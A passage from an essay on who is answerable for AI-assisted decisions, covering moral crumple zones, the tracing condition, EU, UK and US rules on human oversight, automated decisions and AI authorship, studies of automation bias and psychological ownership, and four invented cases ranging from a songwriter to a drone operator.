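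### The moral crumple zone

Organisations can also abuse the search for an answerable person by appointing someone to take the blame. In 2019 the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called this position the "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside, a human operator takes the blame for the failure of a system they had little control over, which protects the technology and the companies behind it. One of Elish's examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after ice blocked its speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots made serious mistakes, but automation had also left them with little practice at flying by hand and then returned control to them at a confusing moment.

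A person can appear to satisfy the tracing condition without having control over the system. The safety driver of a self-driving car may know which situations the car handles badly and expect others to blame her for a crash. But if she has only half a second to react, her understanding does not give her control, and blaming her for reacting too slowly would not be legitimate. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues' requirement that responsibility match ability and authority is meant to rule out such cases. Before naming her as responsible, the company should check that she has enough time, information and power to stop the car. She might still answer for an earlier choice, for instance if she knew the task was impossible and could easily have reported it but didn't.

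Strict answerability could create new crumple zones if employers treat a duty to explain as an admission of guilt. The research leader who has to explain an unforeseeable leak is safe only if her institution recognises that she may have a good excuse and also demands an explanation from the company that provided the agent.

Excusing the operator does not have to leave a responsibility gap, because the designers and deployers can be responsible. They chose to rely on a person who would have half a second to react, and they had months to consider whether this would work.

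But responsibility can rest with them only if one of them satisfies both halves of the tracing condition, and we can't assume that one does. In 2020 Daniël Heikoop and colleagues reported a discussion with 11 Dutch driving examiners, who thought that nobody was responsible, or felt responsible, for making sure drivers understood the assistance systems in their cars. If the same is true of the software at Herbert's company, naming him as the responsible person would only put him in the crumple zone.

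## How the law tests human involvement

Public authorities also have to decide whether a person's part in an outcome counts. If April complained to a data protection regulator, the regulator would have to determine whether Herbert or the software had rejected her. The US Copyright Office has a similar problem when someone applies to register a picture or song made with AI. Even if Herbert sincerely said "This is my decision", his sincerity would not satisfy any of the main European or American rules. The rules differ in what they require, and none requires exactly what the tracing condition does.

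### The power to override

The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on "high-risk" systems, including those used in hiring, credit scoring and medicine. Under Article 14, the companies that provide such a system must design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation*, reprint the article. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, it requires the system to enable its overseers:

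- to understand its relevant capacities and limitations, and monitor it for faults;
- to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output;
- to interpret the output correctly;
- to disregard, override or reverse the output in any particular situation;
- to intervene in the system's operation or stop it safely.

Article 26 requires the organisation that uses the system to assign human oversight to competent, trained people with enough authority. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) points out that someone must be able to override the system, so having a human present is not enough.

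Article 14 concerns what a system's design allows people to do, so Herbert's feelings about his decisions are irrelevant to it. He had the power to override the software, because he could always have ignored its recommendations. But he could not have detected its bias, so a regulator might well conclude that the provider had not enabled him to understand the software's limitations.

The requirement about automation bias offers limited protection, because people can know about a bias and still have it. The doctors in the Pakistani trial reasoned worse with faulty advice despite their training in AI. A strong feeling of ownership might add to the problem, if people who feel that a decision is entirely theirs are slower to suspect that they are relying on the software.

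The first item on the list is close to condition (a) of tracing. No item corresponds to (b), since an overseer can do all five things without realising that others may blame her for what the system does. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024), written shortly before the Act received final approval, relates these provisions to its own conditions for effective oversight: causal power over the system, access to the relevant knowledge, self-control, and intentions that fit the role. An overseer who intends to prevent harm will often expect to be held responsible if it occurs, but Article 14 does not require anyone to check whether she does.

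These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but the EU postponed them through an amending regulation, which came into force on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for standalone high-risk systems, such as hiring software, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

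### Testing whether oversight works

It is still unclear how to establish that oversight is effective. Langer and colleagues contrast two approaches. In one, an auditor uses a checklist to confirm that the overseer knows about automation bias and has had suitable training, and that there is a stop button. This is cheap, but an organisation could tick every item while its overseers kept missing serious errors.

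The alternative is an experiment in which overseers monitor the system for a set time while researchers record whether they detect faulty outputs and override them correctly. This measures what the Act is supposed to achieve, but it requires money and people who can design such studies. The results may not apply to a different workplace, or to the same workplace after a software update or a change of staff. Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two methods, for instance by running an experiment when a checklist is inconclusive.

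Some of the requirements are also hard to test. Researchers cannot score overseers on how well they spot unfair outputs until someone has chosen a definition of fairness, and no system can satisfy all the definitions at once. Langer and colleagues warn that, without concrete standards, almost any arrangement might pass. They are especially worried about audits that rely on explanations produced afterwards, because an organisation can then defend any kind of oversight as the best that was possible.

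European standards bodies are now working on the details, and the postponement gives them more time. According to Data Protection Report, the law will presume that a system complies if its provider follows the published standards. This should help small businesses, which often cannot afford a compliance department. But the presumption could be wrong for a particular system, and its users would then be in much the same position as Herbert, who trusted his software because it was accredited.

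### Decisions without a person

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) lists three exceptions: the decision is necessary for a contract, the law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person must at least be able to obtain human intervention, give their side of the case and contest the decision.

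Herbert's company can therefore benefit when he says "This is my decision". If he really made the decision, Article 22 does not apply and April loses these protections. Europe's data protection authorities anticipated this problem in guidelines they adopted in 2017. Under the guidelines, human involvement must be more than a token gesture, and the person involved must consider all the relevant data and have the authority and competence to change the decision.

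In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union considered a case in which the apparent decision-maker had left most of the decision to someone else's software. A lender had refused OQ a loan after receiving a poor credit score from the German agency SCHUFA. SCHUFA maintained that it only calculated scores and that lenders made the decisions. The court ruled, in the operative wording given by the law firm Michalsons, that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

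The court had evidence of how strongly the score influenced banks. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* reports that a low score led banks to refuse the loan "in almost all cases", whether or not their staff took part. The score's influence would have been the same even if a loan officer sincerely felt that the refusal was hers.

However, high agreement alone does not prove reliance, as with Douer and Meyer's responsibility share. A loan officer may have reached her own conclusions before she saw the scores, but her bank would need a record of them to show this.

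The judgment resembles tracing in that the court looked past the last person in the chain. If only the lender's refusal had counted as the decision, OQ could not have used Article 22 against SCHUFA, and the lender would usually have been unable to explain a score it had not calculated. The court wanted to prevent this gap in legal protection, but it did not ask whether anyone at SCHUFA understood the scores' possible effects on people or expected to answer for them.

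### When a company says that people reviewed the decision

Uber deactivated the accounts of several drivers for alleged fraud and argued in court that a team in Kraków had investigated each case by hand. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal rejected this defence in April 2023. According to Fountain Court, a London barristers' chambers, the judges overturned an earlier ruling in Uber's favour and found that the human reviews were not "much more than a purely symbolic act".

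WageIndicator's *Uber / Drivers* (2023) reports that nobody had spoken to the drivers, and that the court had no examples or figures for cases in which the team contacted a blocked driver and used the conversation to decide whether to make the block permanent. So the employees in Kraków may have looked at every file and honestly believed that they were deciding, but Uber had not shown that their work affected the outcome.

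In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for automatically deactivating drivers' accounts. *Automated decisions* (2026), by CNIL, the French regulator that helped with the case, reports that the Dutch authority found no human intervention at all when Uber blocked drivers for suspected fraud or low customer ratings. Sterling's Reuters report, *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, says that Uber intends to appeal and maintains that its policies include human reviews. Such a policy would not show that anyone had reviewed a particular driver's case.

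### "Meaningful human involvement" in the United Kingdom

Under the UK's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it, a phrase European regulators had used only in guidance. Since 5 February 2026, organisations have been allowed to make most significant decisions this way, as long as they tell people and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter limits apply to decisions that use sensitive data, such as data about health or ethnicity.

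The Act does not define "meaningful", except that anyone assessing a decision must consider how far it rests on profiling. The regulator, known as the ICO, supplies more detail in draft guidance from March 2026, the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM* (2026). Its criteria cover several different things:

| What matters | What the draft guidance requires of the person |
|---|---|
| Authority | Discretion and authority to alter the decision |
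| Competence | Training and qualifications to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks |
| Time | Review before the organisation applies the decision, while it can still change |
| Information | Taking into account the data and factors behind the decision |
| Influence | The ability to affect the outcome, and a review that has an actual impact on it |

These criteria apply to every decision about a person, so spot checks are not enough. Organisations should keep a record of how the human took part. The guidance does not mention whether the reviewer feels the decision is hers.

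The ICO had good reason not to rely on people's own descriptions. Its *Meaningful human involvement*, part of a report on recruitment, examined how employers used automated tools. Most employers thought the tools only supported their decisions, because hiring managers reviewed the scores and selected candidates by hand, but the evidence suggested that in practice the tools were making the decisions. Employers could not consistently show how they stopped managers from relying too much on scores when there were many applications, and managers often seemed unlikely to look at candidates who had scored badly.

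In the ICO's case study, a tool marks each candidate red, amber or green. The manager is trained to review all the scores and can read every candidate's answers, but she concentrates on the green candidates and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO classifies these rejections as solely automated, even though she clicked the button. The law could therefore classify decisions about two applicants for the same job differently. Herbert's statement might be true of the applicants he hired but false of April.

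None of this guidance is final. Arnold & Porter's *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code* (2026) reports that the consultation closed in May and that a statutory code, which courts will have to take into account, is unlikely to take effect before 2027. In mid-November, the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still described its guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming. Ministers can also change the test, because the Act lets them make regulations, subject to Parliament's approval, that specify when human involvement does or does not count as meaningful. Such a regulation could change the legal status of Herbert's decision even if he acted in the same way.

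The same Act has a much weaker test for the intelligence services. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if the process includes no opportunity for a human being "to accept, reject or influence the decision". The person in Horowitz and Scharre's example, who presses a button to fire whenever a light goes on, could pass this test if they were free not to press it.

### Control over expression

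US copyright law protects only human authorship, so it has to separate the human and machine contributions to a work. In January 2025, the US Copyright Office concluded in the second part of its report *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* that, with the technology then generally available, prompts alone do not give people enough control over the output to make them its authors. A prompt mostly conveys ideas, which copyright does not protect, and the system determines how to express them.

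The Office did not think that rewriting a prompt many times changes this, and compared it to rolling the dice again. Hard work makes no difference either, because the Supreme Court decided in 1991 that copyright depends on originality, not effort. The legal test therefore differs sharply from the feeling of ownership. The drummer who felt that a song was more theirs because they had "put it in all the work" was giving a reason that does not count under US copyright law.

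The report recognises three ways in which people can own rights in work made with AI:

- their own material, such as a drawing or a melody, may remain perceptible in the output;
- they may select and arrange pieces of AI-generated material in a creative way;
- they may modify the output creatively.

In each case, the copyright covers only the human contribution. A pianist who gives software an original motif keeps the rights in that motif if listeners can still hear it in the result, but does not gain rights in everything the software added. Choosing one output from many is generally not enough for copyright, since the person did not control what the options contained. The students who ran a song generator about 50 times and kept the best melody would probably not own it, though they might own the arrangement if they had built a song from parts of several outputs.

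Some creators will find this too strict. On Cao's account, a songwriter who rejected versions of a chorus until one expressed what she meant could be its author, because her reasons directed the work. The Copyright Office would probably treat her instructions as prompts and her final choice as a selection among options she did not control. The Office accepted that its conclusion about prompts might change if later systems gave users more control over expression.

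### What the courts have decided

American courts have settled the easiest case. Stephen Thaler applied to register an image and named his AI system, the "Creativity Machine", as its only author. The Copyright Office refused, and a federal appeals court upheld the refusal in March 2025 (Frankfurt Kurnit, *Copyrighting AI and Art*, 2026). The Supreme Court declined to review the ruling (Reed Smith, *Supreme Court Denies Certiorari in Thaler v. Perlmutter*). Thaler had told the Office that no human contributed creatively, so the case did not establish how much a person must contribute to qualify for copyright.

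Jason Allen's case is more difficult. He used the image generator Midjourney to make *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*, which won a prize at the Colorado State Fair in 2022. According to the law firm Romano Law, he says in court filings that he spent more than 100 hours on prompts, selection and editing. Mondaq's *It Is Striking, It Is Award-Winning, Is It Entitled to Copyright Protection* adds that he claims he visualised the image independently and used the machine only to help him create it. The Copyright Office accepted that his own Photoshop edits were original enough to protect, but it refused the registration because he would not exclude the AI-generated parts.

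The government's lawyers describe the same process very differently, writing in the US Copyright Office's *US Reply Brief and Cross Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) that Allen selected his favourite from an array of images and "modestly revised" it. His claim can be rejected without doubting his sincerity. The two sides disagree mainly about whether his prompts controlled the details of the image or only started the process that produced it. The case was still pending in late May, according to Faegre Drinker's *Can AI Prompting Satisfy the Copyright Office's Human Authorship Requirement* (2026).

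Ankit Sahni sued the Copyright Office in May 2026 after it refused to register an image made with an AI program. He had given the program a Van Gogh painting and his own photograph of a sunset, and told it how strongly to apply the painting's style to the photograph. The Office considered that the program, and not Sahni, had produced the new expression. Like musicians who claim a song because it grew from their own phrase, Sahni had supplied starting material, but he could own the photograph and still have no rights in what the program made from it.

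Sincerity has one limited role in copyright. Applicants must disclose which parts of a work AI generated, and a court can disregard a registration if the applicant knowingly gave false information that would have led the Copyright Office to refuse it. In *Unicolors v. H&M* (2022), the Supreme Court held that an honest mistake does not have this effect, even if the mistake was about the law. An applicant who believed that an AI-generated chorus was her own work might therefore keep her registration, but her belief would not give her any rights in the chorus.

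### Awards for human work

The rules the Recording Academy announced for the Grammys in 2023 allowed only human creators to win, but a work could contain AI-generated material if the human authorship was meaningful and more than trivial. The human contribution also had to match the category. A singer who performed an AI-written song could compete for a performance award but not for a songwriting award, which required a meaningful human contribution to the music or lyrics.

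The category rule lets the Academy credit one part of a song separately from the whole. The singer and ukulele player who felt no ownership of another person's song could still have qualified for credit as a performer. However, "meaningful" is no more precise in the Academy's rules than in British law.

### Where the legal tests and tracing disagree

Each test can give a different answer from the tracing condition, in either direction:

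| Test | Test met, but the person fails tracing | Test failed, but someone satisfies tracing |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | A trained overseer knows the software's limits and can override it, but her employer has convinced her that only the vendor is answerable | An analyst knows the software's limits and expects to answer for approving it, but the staff who use it cannot override it |
| GDPR and UK rules on automated decisions | A trained manager weighs every file carefully, but could not have discovered a hidden bias | An executive lets the software reject people unreviewed, knowing its error rates and that others may blame him |
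| US copyright | A songwriter writes lyrics for a generated tune, with no way of knowing that the tune copies an existing song | A man uses one prompt to make a fake recording of a politician, knowing the harm it could do and that people may blame him |
| Recording Academy rules | A singer performs a generated song beautifully but cannot find out what the generator copied | A producer understands the generator thoroughly and accepts responsibility for a track that it made by itself |

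The disagreement is clearest for designers. The ICO's draft guidance excludes people who only design or build a system, because they do their work long before anyone decides about a particular applicant. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven include designers among the people through whom tracing can hold. Both positions make sense, given their purposes. April needs someone who can look at her application and change the result, which a designer usually can't do. But it may be much fairer to hold the designer answerable for the software's bias than the manager who read her file.

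Breaking a rule about human involvement therefore does not create a responsibility gap by itself. The Dutch authority found that nobody intervened when Uber's systems blocked drivers, but someone at Uber may have chosen that arrangement, understood its likely effects and known that drivers could blame them for it. That person would satisfy the tracing condition, and might also be more culpable than a reviewer who had tried to check each case and failed.

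Legal authorship is even further from moral responsibility, because it exists to settle rights in a work. Under American law, an employer is normally the legal author of what its employees create as part of their jobs, even if no manager ever looked at it. This gives the company the right to sell the work, but it does not show who understood what the work might do. The employee who wrote it may be the one who should answer for it.

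Legal liability can also differ from both. In the United States, someone can infringe copyright without knowing that they are copying, so the songwriter with the generated tune might have to pay damages even though she did nothing blameworthy. The man who made the fake recording contributed only a prompt, so he might not be its author or own copyright in it, but he would still be liable to the politician for making it.

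## The test applied to a song and three oversight decisions

The law mostly disregards how people feel about their work. Someone applying the tracing condition could do the same, but musicians have reported a lot about what working with AI is like. It would be useful if their reports also applied to officials who decide benefit claims or operators who supervise drones.

### How far the comparison with music holds

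A song's success depends partly on whether it satisfies the musician. The jazz guitarist in Krol and colleagues' Rhapsody Refiner trial described listening to each variation and deciding "I do like this, I don't like this". Disliking a variation was a good enough reason to discard it. An official can be just as satisfied with a wrong decision, because eligibility for a benefit depends on the facts and the rules, and a mistake harms the claimant rather than the official.

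The guitarist also heard every variation before using it, and had four weeks to change his mind. Officials usually have less time and learn less about their mistakes. Spanish police use software called VioGén to estimate the risk that a woman will suffer further domestic violence. One chief inspector's officers handle about ten reports of gender violence a day, according to the BBC's *Police algorithm said Lina was at 'medium' risk. Then she was killed*. Officers who wrongly accept a low score may find out only when someone is hurt, and they may never find out that a high score was wrong, because it will look as if police protection worked.

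Musicians can miss mistakes too. The guitarist can judge by listening whether a phrase suits his song, but not whether the software copied it from someone else's.

The feeling of ownership also seems to work similarly in both settings. *Subjective task load and psychological ownership in generative AI collaborative music creation* (He, 2026) compares two levels of AI involvement, which the other music studies did not. In the study, 162 students each made a 30-second piece. For some, the AI only suggested chords or short continuations. For others, it generated the whole piece and they could make at most one small edit. On a seven-point scale, novices' average ownership was 4.9 in the first group and 4.0 in the second, and trained musicians' was 5.2 and 3.8. People felt less ownership when they did less, but average ratings were still near the middle of the scale among those who could make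 only one small edit.

People describe everyday work in similar terms. For *Ownership in AI-Assisted Everyday Tasks*, Wei, Subbiah and colleagues (2026) asked people to describe one task done with AI that felt like their own and one that did not. Work tended not to feel like their own when they had only approved what the AI produced. One respondent wrote, "I was in the loop, but I wasn't in charge." The 64 usable responses came mostly from heavy AI users in the researchers' own networks, so they don't show how common this feeling is.

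A much larger experiment complicates the comparison. In *ChatGPT, what am I missing?*, Ma, Jazmati and colleagues (2026) gave 800 people 15 minutes and 15 documents to prepare for a negotiation over food aid to a refugee camp. One group had no AI, one had a chatbot, one received a finished AI analysis, and one directed the AI as it built an analysis step by step. On average, people with AI covered slightly more of the important points but felt less ownership of their preparation. Those who directed the analysis felt no more ownership than those who received it finished, but all four groups felt about equally in control of the process.

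Directing the analysis did not strengthen the feeling of ownership among Ma and colleagues' participants, which suggests that control alone is not enough to produce it. Their result may differ from Krol and colleagues' because the musicians supplied the first phrase themselves, whereas Ma and colleagues' participants directed an analysis that the AI wrote. Ma and colleagues' experiment also shows that when work is judged against facts, people can do better work that feels less like theirs, so an organisation should not simply try to maximise ownership.

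Low ownership may still have practical consequences. *Optimized but Unowned* (2026) found that people felt less ownership of personal goals that AI had written for them, and that those who felt more ownership were more likely to start acting on their goals. One of Wei and colleagues' respondents understood little of an AI-assisted codebase and expected to be annoyed at having to fix it because "I don't even feel responsible for it". An official who feels that way about a decision may be slow to correct it.

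### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

In oversight, the closest equivalent to supplying the song's first phrase is having people record their own decision before they see the AI's. If the lesson from music carries over, this should increase both their contribution and their feeling of ownership.

In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) tested whether people judge less accurately when they see an AI's assessment first. In their first experiment, 150 people read witness statements about three criminal cases and rated each defendant's probability of guilt as low, medium or high. A simulated AI system also assessed each case and got the last one wrong. In that case, 66% of the people who made their judgment before seeing the AI's assessment were right, compared with 37% of those who saw the assessment first.

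However, the advantage did not last. When the first group saw the wrong assessment and had to confirm or modify it, only 43% gave the right answer, compared with 34% of the other group, and the difference was not statistically significant. Few people adopted the AI's wrong answer outright. In the group that had judged first, 10 of the 74 did so, while 32 settled on "medium", so the AI seems to have made people doubt themselves more than it persuaded them. In a second experiment with 260 people, those who judged first were again more accurate until they saw the AI's errors, and then did no better than the others.

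Experts may hold on to their first judgments more firmly. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues had 19 veterinary radiologists check 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings. Eleven saw the AI's answers from the start, and the other eight saw them only after recording a provisional diagnosis. The eight then changed only 70 of their 10,560 answers. They agreed with the AI less often than the other group did, both when it was right and when it was wrong, so their overall accuracy was about the same (90%, against 91%). The AI alone scored 94%. Recording a diagnosis first took no longer on average, but the eight found the AI less useful.

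A first judgment can therefore preserve a person's mistakes as well as their insights. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports an exploratory analysis of 206 answers that differed from an AI system's. The more confident people had been in their own answer, the less likely they were to switch to the AI's, even after allowing for which of the two was right.

People may also dislike having to stop and think before they accept an AI's suggestion. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) summarises earlier research on designs that require this. The designs that reduced overreliance most were often the ones users found frustrating or cumbersome.

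The evidence from decision support supports part of the lesson. People who judge first have a recorded judgment of their own to contribute, but they may still abandon it, and the final decision may not be better. Agudo and colleagues suggest using AI as a second opinion and letting a third party decide when the AI and the person disagree. None of these experiments reports whether judging first increased psychological ownership. The closest evidence is a study of writing, cited by Ma and colleagues, that linked passive use of AI-generated content to lower ownership than drafting first and then asking AI to refine the draft.

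### A songwriter and 40 variations

The following four cases are invented. Each concerns work already done, so the capacity reading of the tracing condition applies. This reading requires only that the person could have understood the system and their own answerability.

A songwriter writes a melody and has an AI tool produce 40 variations. She listens to them all, keeps three and rewrites them for a song she releases under her own name. She feels the song is hers. She has saved the melody, the variations and every draft.

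Her contribution is clear from the files. The melody came first, she rejected 37 variations, and the drafts show how she changed the other three. It does not matter much whether she could have thought of those three herself. In Wei and colleagues' survey, only 42% of people said they could definitely have done their high-ownership task without AI, compared with 63% for the low-ownership task. Some of them had written stories they could not illustrate and used AI to produce the pictures they had imagined.

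Suppose part of her song matches an older one because the tool copied it. The manual warns that this can happen, so she was in a position to know, even if she never opened it. Any songwriter can also understand that people may blame her for releasing a copied tune. Tracing therefore holds through her, and it may also hold through someone at the developer who knew how often the tool copies, or someone at her record label who knew the risk and decided not to check.

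If the developer had assured users that the tool never reproduced existing music, and she had no practical way of finding the older song, responsibility for the copying would instead trace back to the developer.

### A benefits officer who follows 198 of 200 recommendations

A benefits officer decides 200 claims with software that recommends granting half and refusing half. She overrides one recommendation of each kind and follows the other 198. When a claimant complains about a refusal, she insists that all the decisions were hers. The agency has kept only the recommendations and the final decisions.

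Her share of responsibility is about 8% by Douer and Meyer's formula, but that does not show that she was careless, and her high rate of agreement does not show that the software is good. Agudo and colleagues cite RisCanvi, which estimates whether prisoners in Catalonia will reoffend. Officials disagreed with it only 3.2% of the time, although just 18% of the prisoners it classified as high-risk went on to reoffend. Spanish police accept about 95% of VioGén's scores, although they are trained to overrule them when the evidence warrants it, according to The Star's *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025).

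Her insistence adds little, because people can sincerely say the same after following an AI system. In *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026), a study of moral choices, people who had seen an AI's reasoning treated it as a guide to the correct answer without feeling they had given up their agency. One participant described "making this decision entirely on my own".

What she says is better evidence of answerability. Someone who tells a claimant that a decision was hers presumably expects to defend it. But nothing in the record shows that she knew, or could have found out, which claims the software tends to get wrong, so we cannot say that tracing holds through her. The agency should also look at the official who bought the software and saw its test results, and at the manager who set how many claims each officer must handle a day.

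Notes she had made before seeing the recommendations could establish her contribution. To establish that she satisfies the tracing condition, we would need to know what the agency had told her. If it had given her the software's error rates for each type of claim and enough time to use them, she would satisfy the condition even if she had approved every recommendation within eight seconds, because carelessness would not excuse her.

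### A claims examiner who says "the system does it"

A claims examiner at an insurance company records his decision on each claim before the AI's decision appears. The two decisions match in 97% of cases. The company has planted 20 errors among the AI's decisions, and he rejected 18 of them. He receives monthly figures on the kinds of claim the AI gets wrong, and under his job description he answers for his decisions if customers complain. When a colleague asks about his work, he says that the system does it.

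If his decisions are balanced like the benefits officer's, his responsibility share is still only about 19%. But his earlier notes show that he reached nearly all of these decisions himself. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out that we cannot infer reliance on an AI when a person's initial decision already agreed with its advice. This happened with the radiologists who made a provisional diagnosis. Their final answers matched the AI's on 89% of findings, but they changed fewer than 1% of their answers, so almost all of that agreement existed before they saw the AI's conclusions.

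The planted errors show that he can also judge correctly when the AI gives a wrong answer, which many of Agudo and colleagues' participants could not do. He disagrees with only 3% of the AI's ordinary decisions, so he did not catch the errors by objecting to everything. Twenty errors is a small sample, so his long-run catch rate could plausibly be as low as 70%, but even that would be a substantial contribution.

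His remark may mean only that the work is dull. Wei and colleagues' respondents often disowned routine tasks they could have done themselves but preferred to delegate. Or he may mean that the AI would have made nearly all the same decisions without him, which is true. Neither meaning would excuse him if he wrongly rejected a claim. The monthly figures allow him to understand the system, and he knows from his job description that he must answer for his decisions, so tracing holds through him. It may also hold through the claims manager who arranged the tests and reads the results.

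The company should still ask him what he meant before relying on him for future decisions.

The verdict on tracing would reverse if the company had convinced him that only the AI's vendor was answerable, because he would have had good reason to expect any blame to fall on someone else. Other discoveries would affect only his contribution. For example, timestamps might show that he usually looked at the AI's decision before recording his own, or the AI might have written the summaries he based his first judgment on.

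### An operator with one button

An operator supervises delivery drones. When a drone is in trouble, her screen shows the action the AI has chosen and a single button marked "Approve". If she does not press it within seven seconds, the drone carries out the action anyway. One day she presses the button, and the drone lands on a road and causes an accident. The log records the time of her click. She says she feels no responsibility for what happened.

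She is right, but we know this from how the button works, not from her feeling. The landing would have happened whatever she did, so she contributed nothing to it. She may understand the drone very well and even expect her employer to blame her, but (b) requires legitimate grounds for blame, so tracing does not hold through her.

Asking operators who is responsible may not help the company find the right person. In Faas and colleagues' drone experiment, people with only one available action did not hold the AI's developer any more responsible than the other participants did. The company should consider the manager who approved the one-button design, and whoever at the developer knew how the AI chose landing sites. The manager may have wanted to prevent operators' mistakes, but someone who removes an operator's choice for safety should expect to answer for the result. If nobody involved knew,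 or could have known, that the AI might choose a road, there is a responsibility gap even though an operator clicked the button.

The verdict would be different if she could have stopped the landing by withholding her approval, and had enough time and information to recognise the road. She would then have had a veto, whatever she felt about it. She might also have to answer for the accident if she had seen drones choose roads before and had not reported it.

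| | Songwriter | Benefits officer | Claims examiner | Operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution | Large | Unknown | Large | None |
| Understanding | Could have read the warning about copying | Unknown | Receives figures on the AI's errors | Possibly good, but she could not use it |
| Answerability | Could expect blame for copying | Seems to expect it | Job description makes it clear | Blame would not be legitimate |
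| Psychological ownership | High | High | Low | None |
| Record | Melody, variations and drafts | Recommendations and final decisions only | First judgments and planted-error results | Time of the click |
| Does tracing hold through this person? | Yes | Not established | Yes | No |
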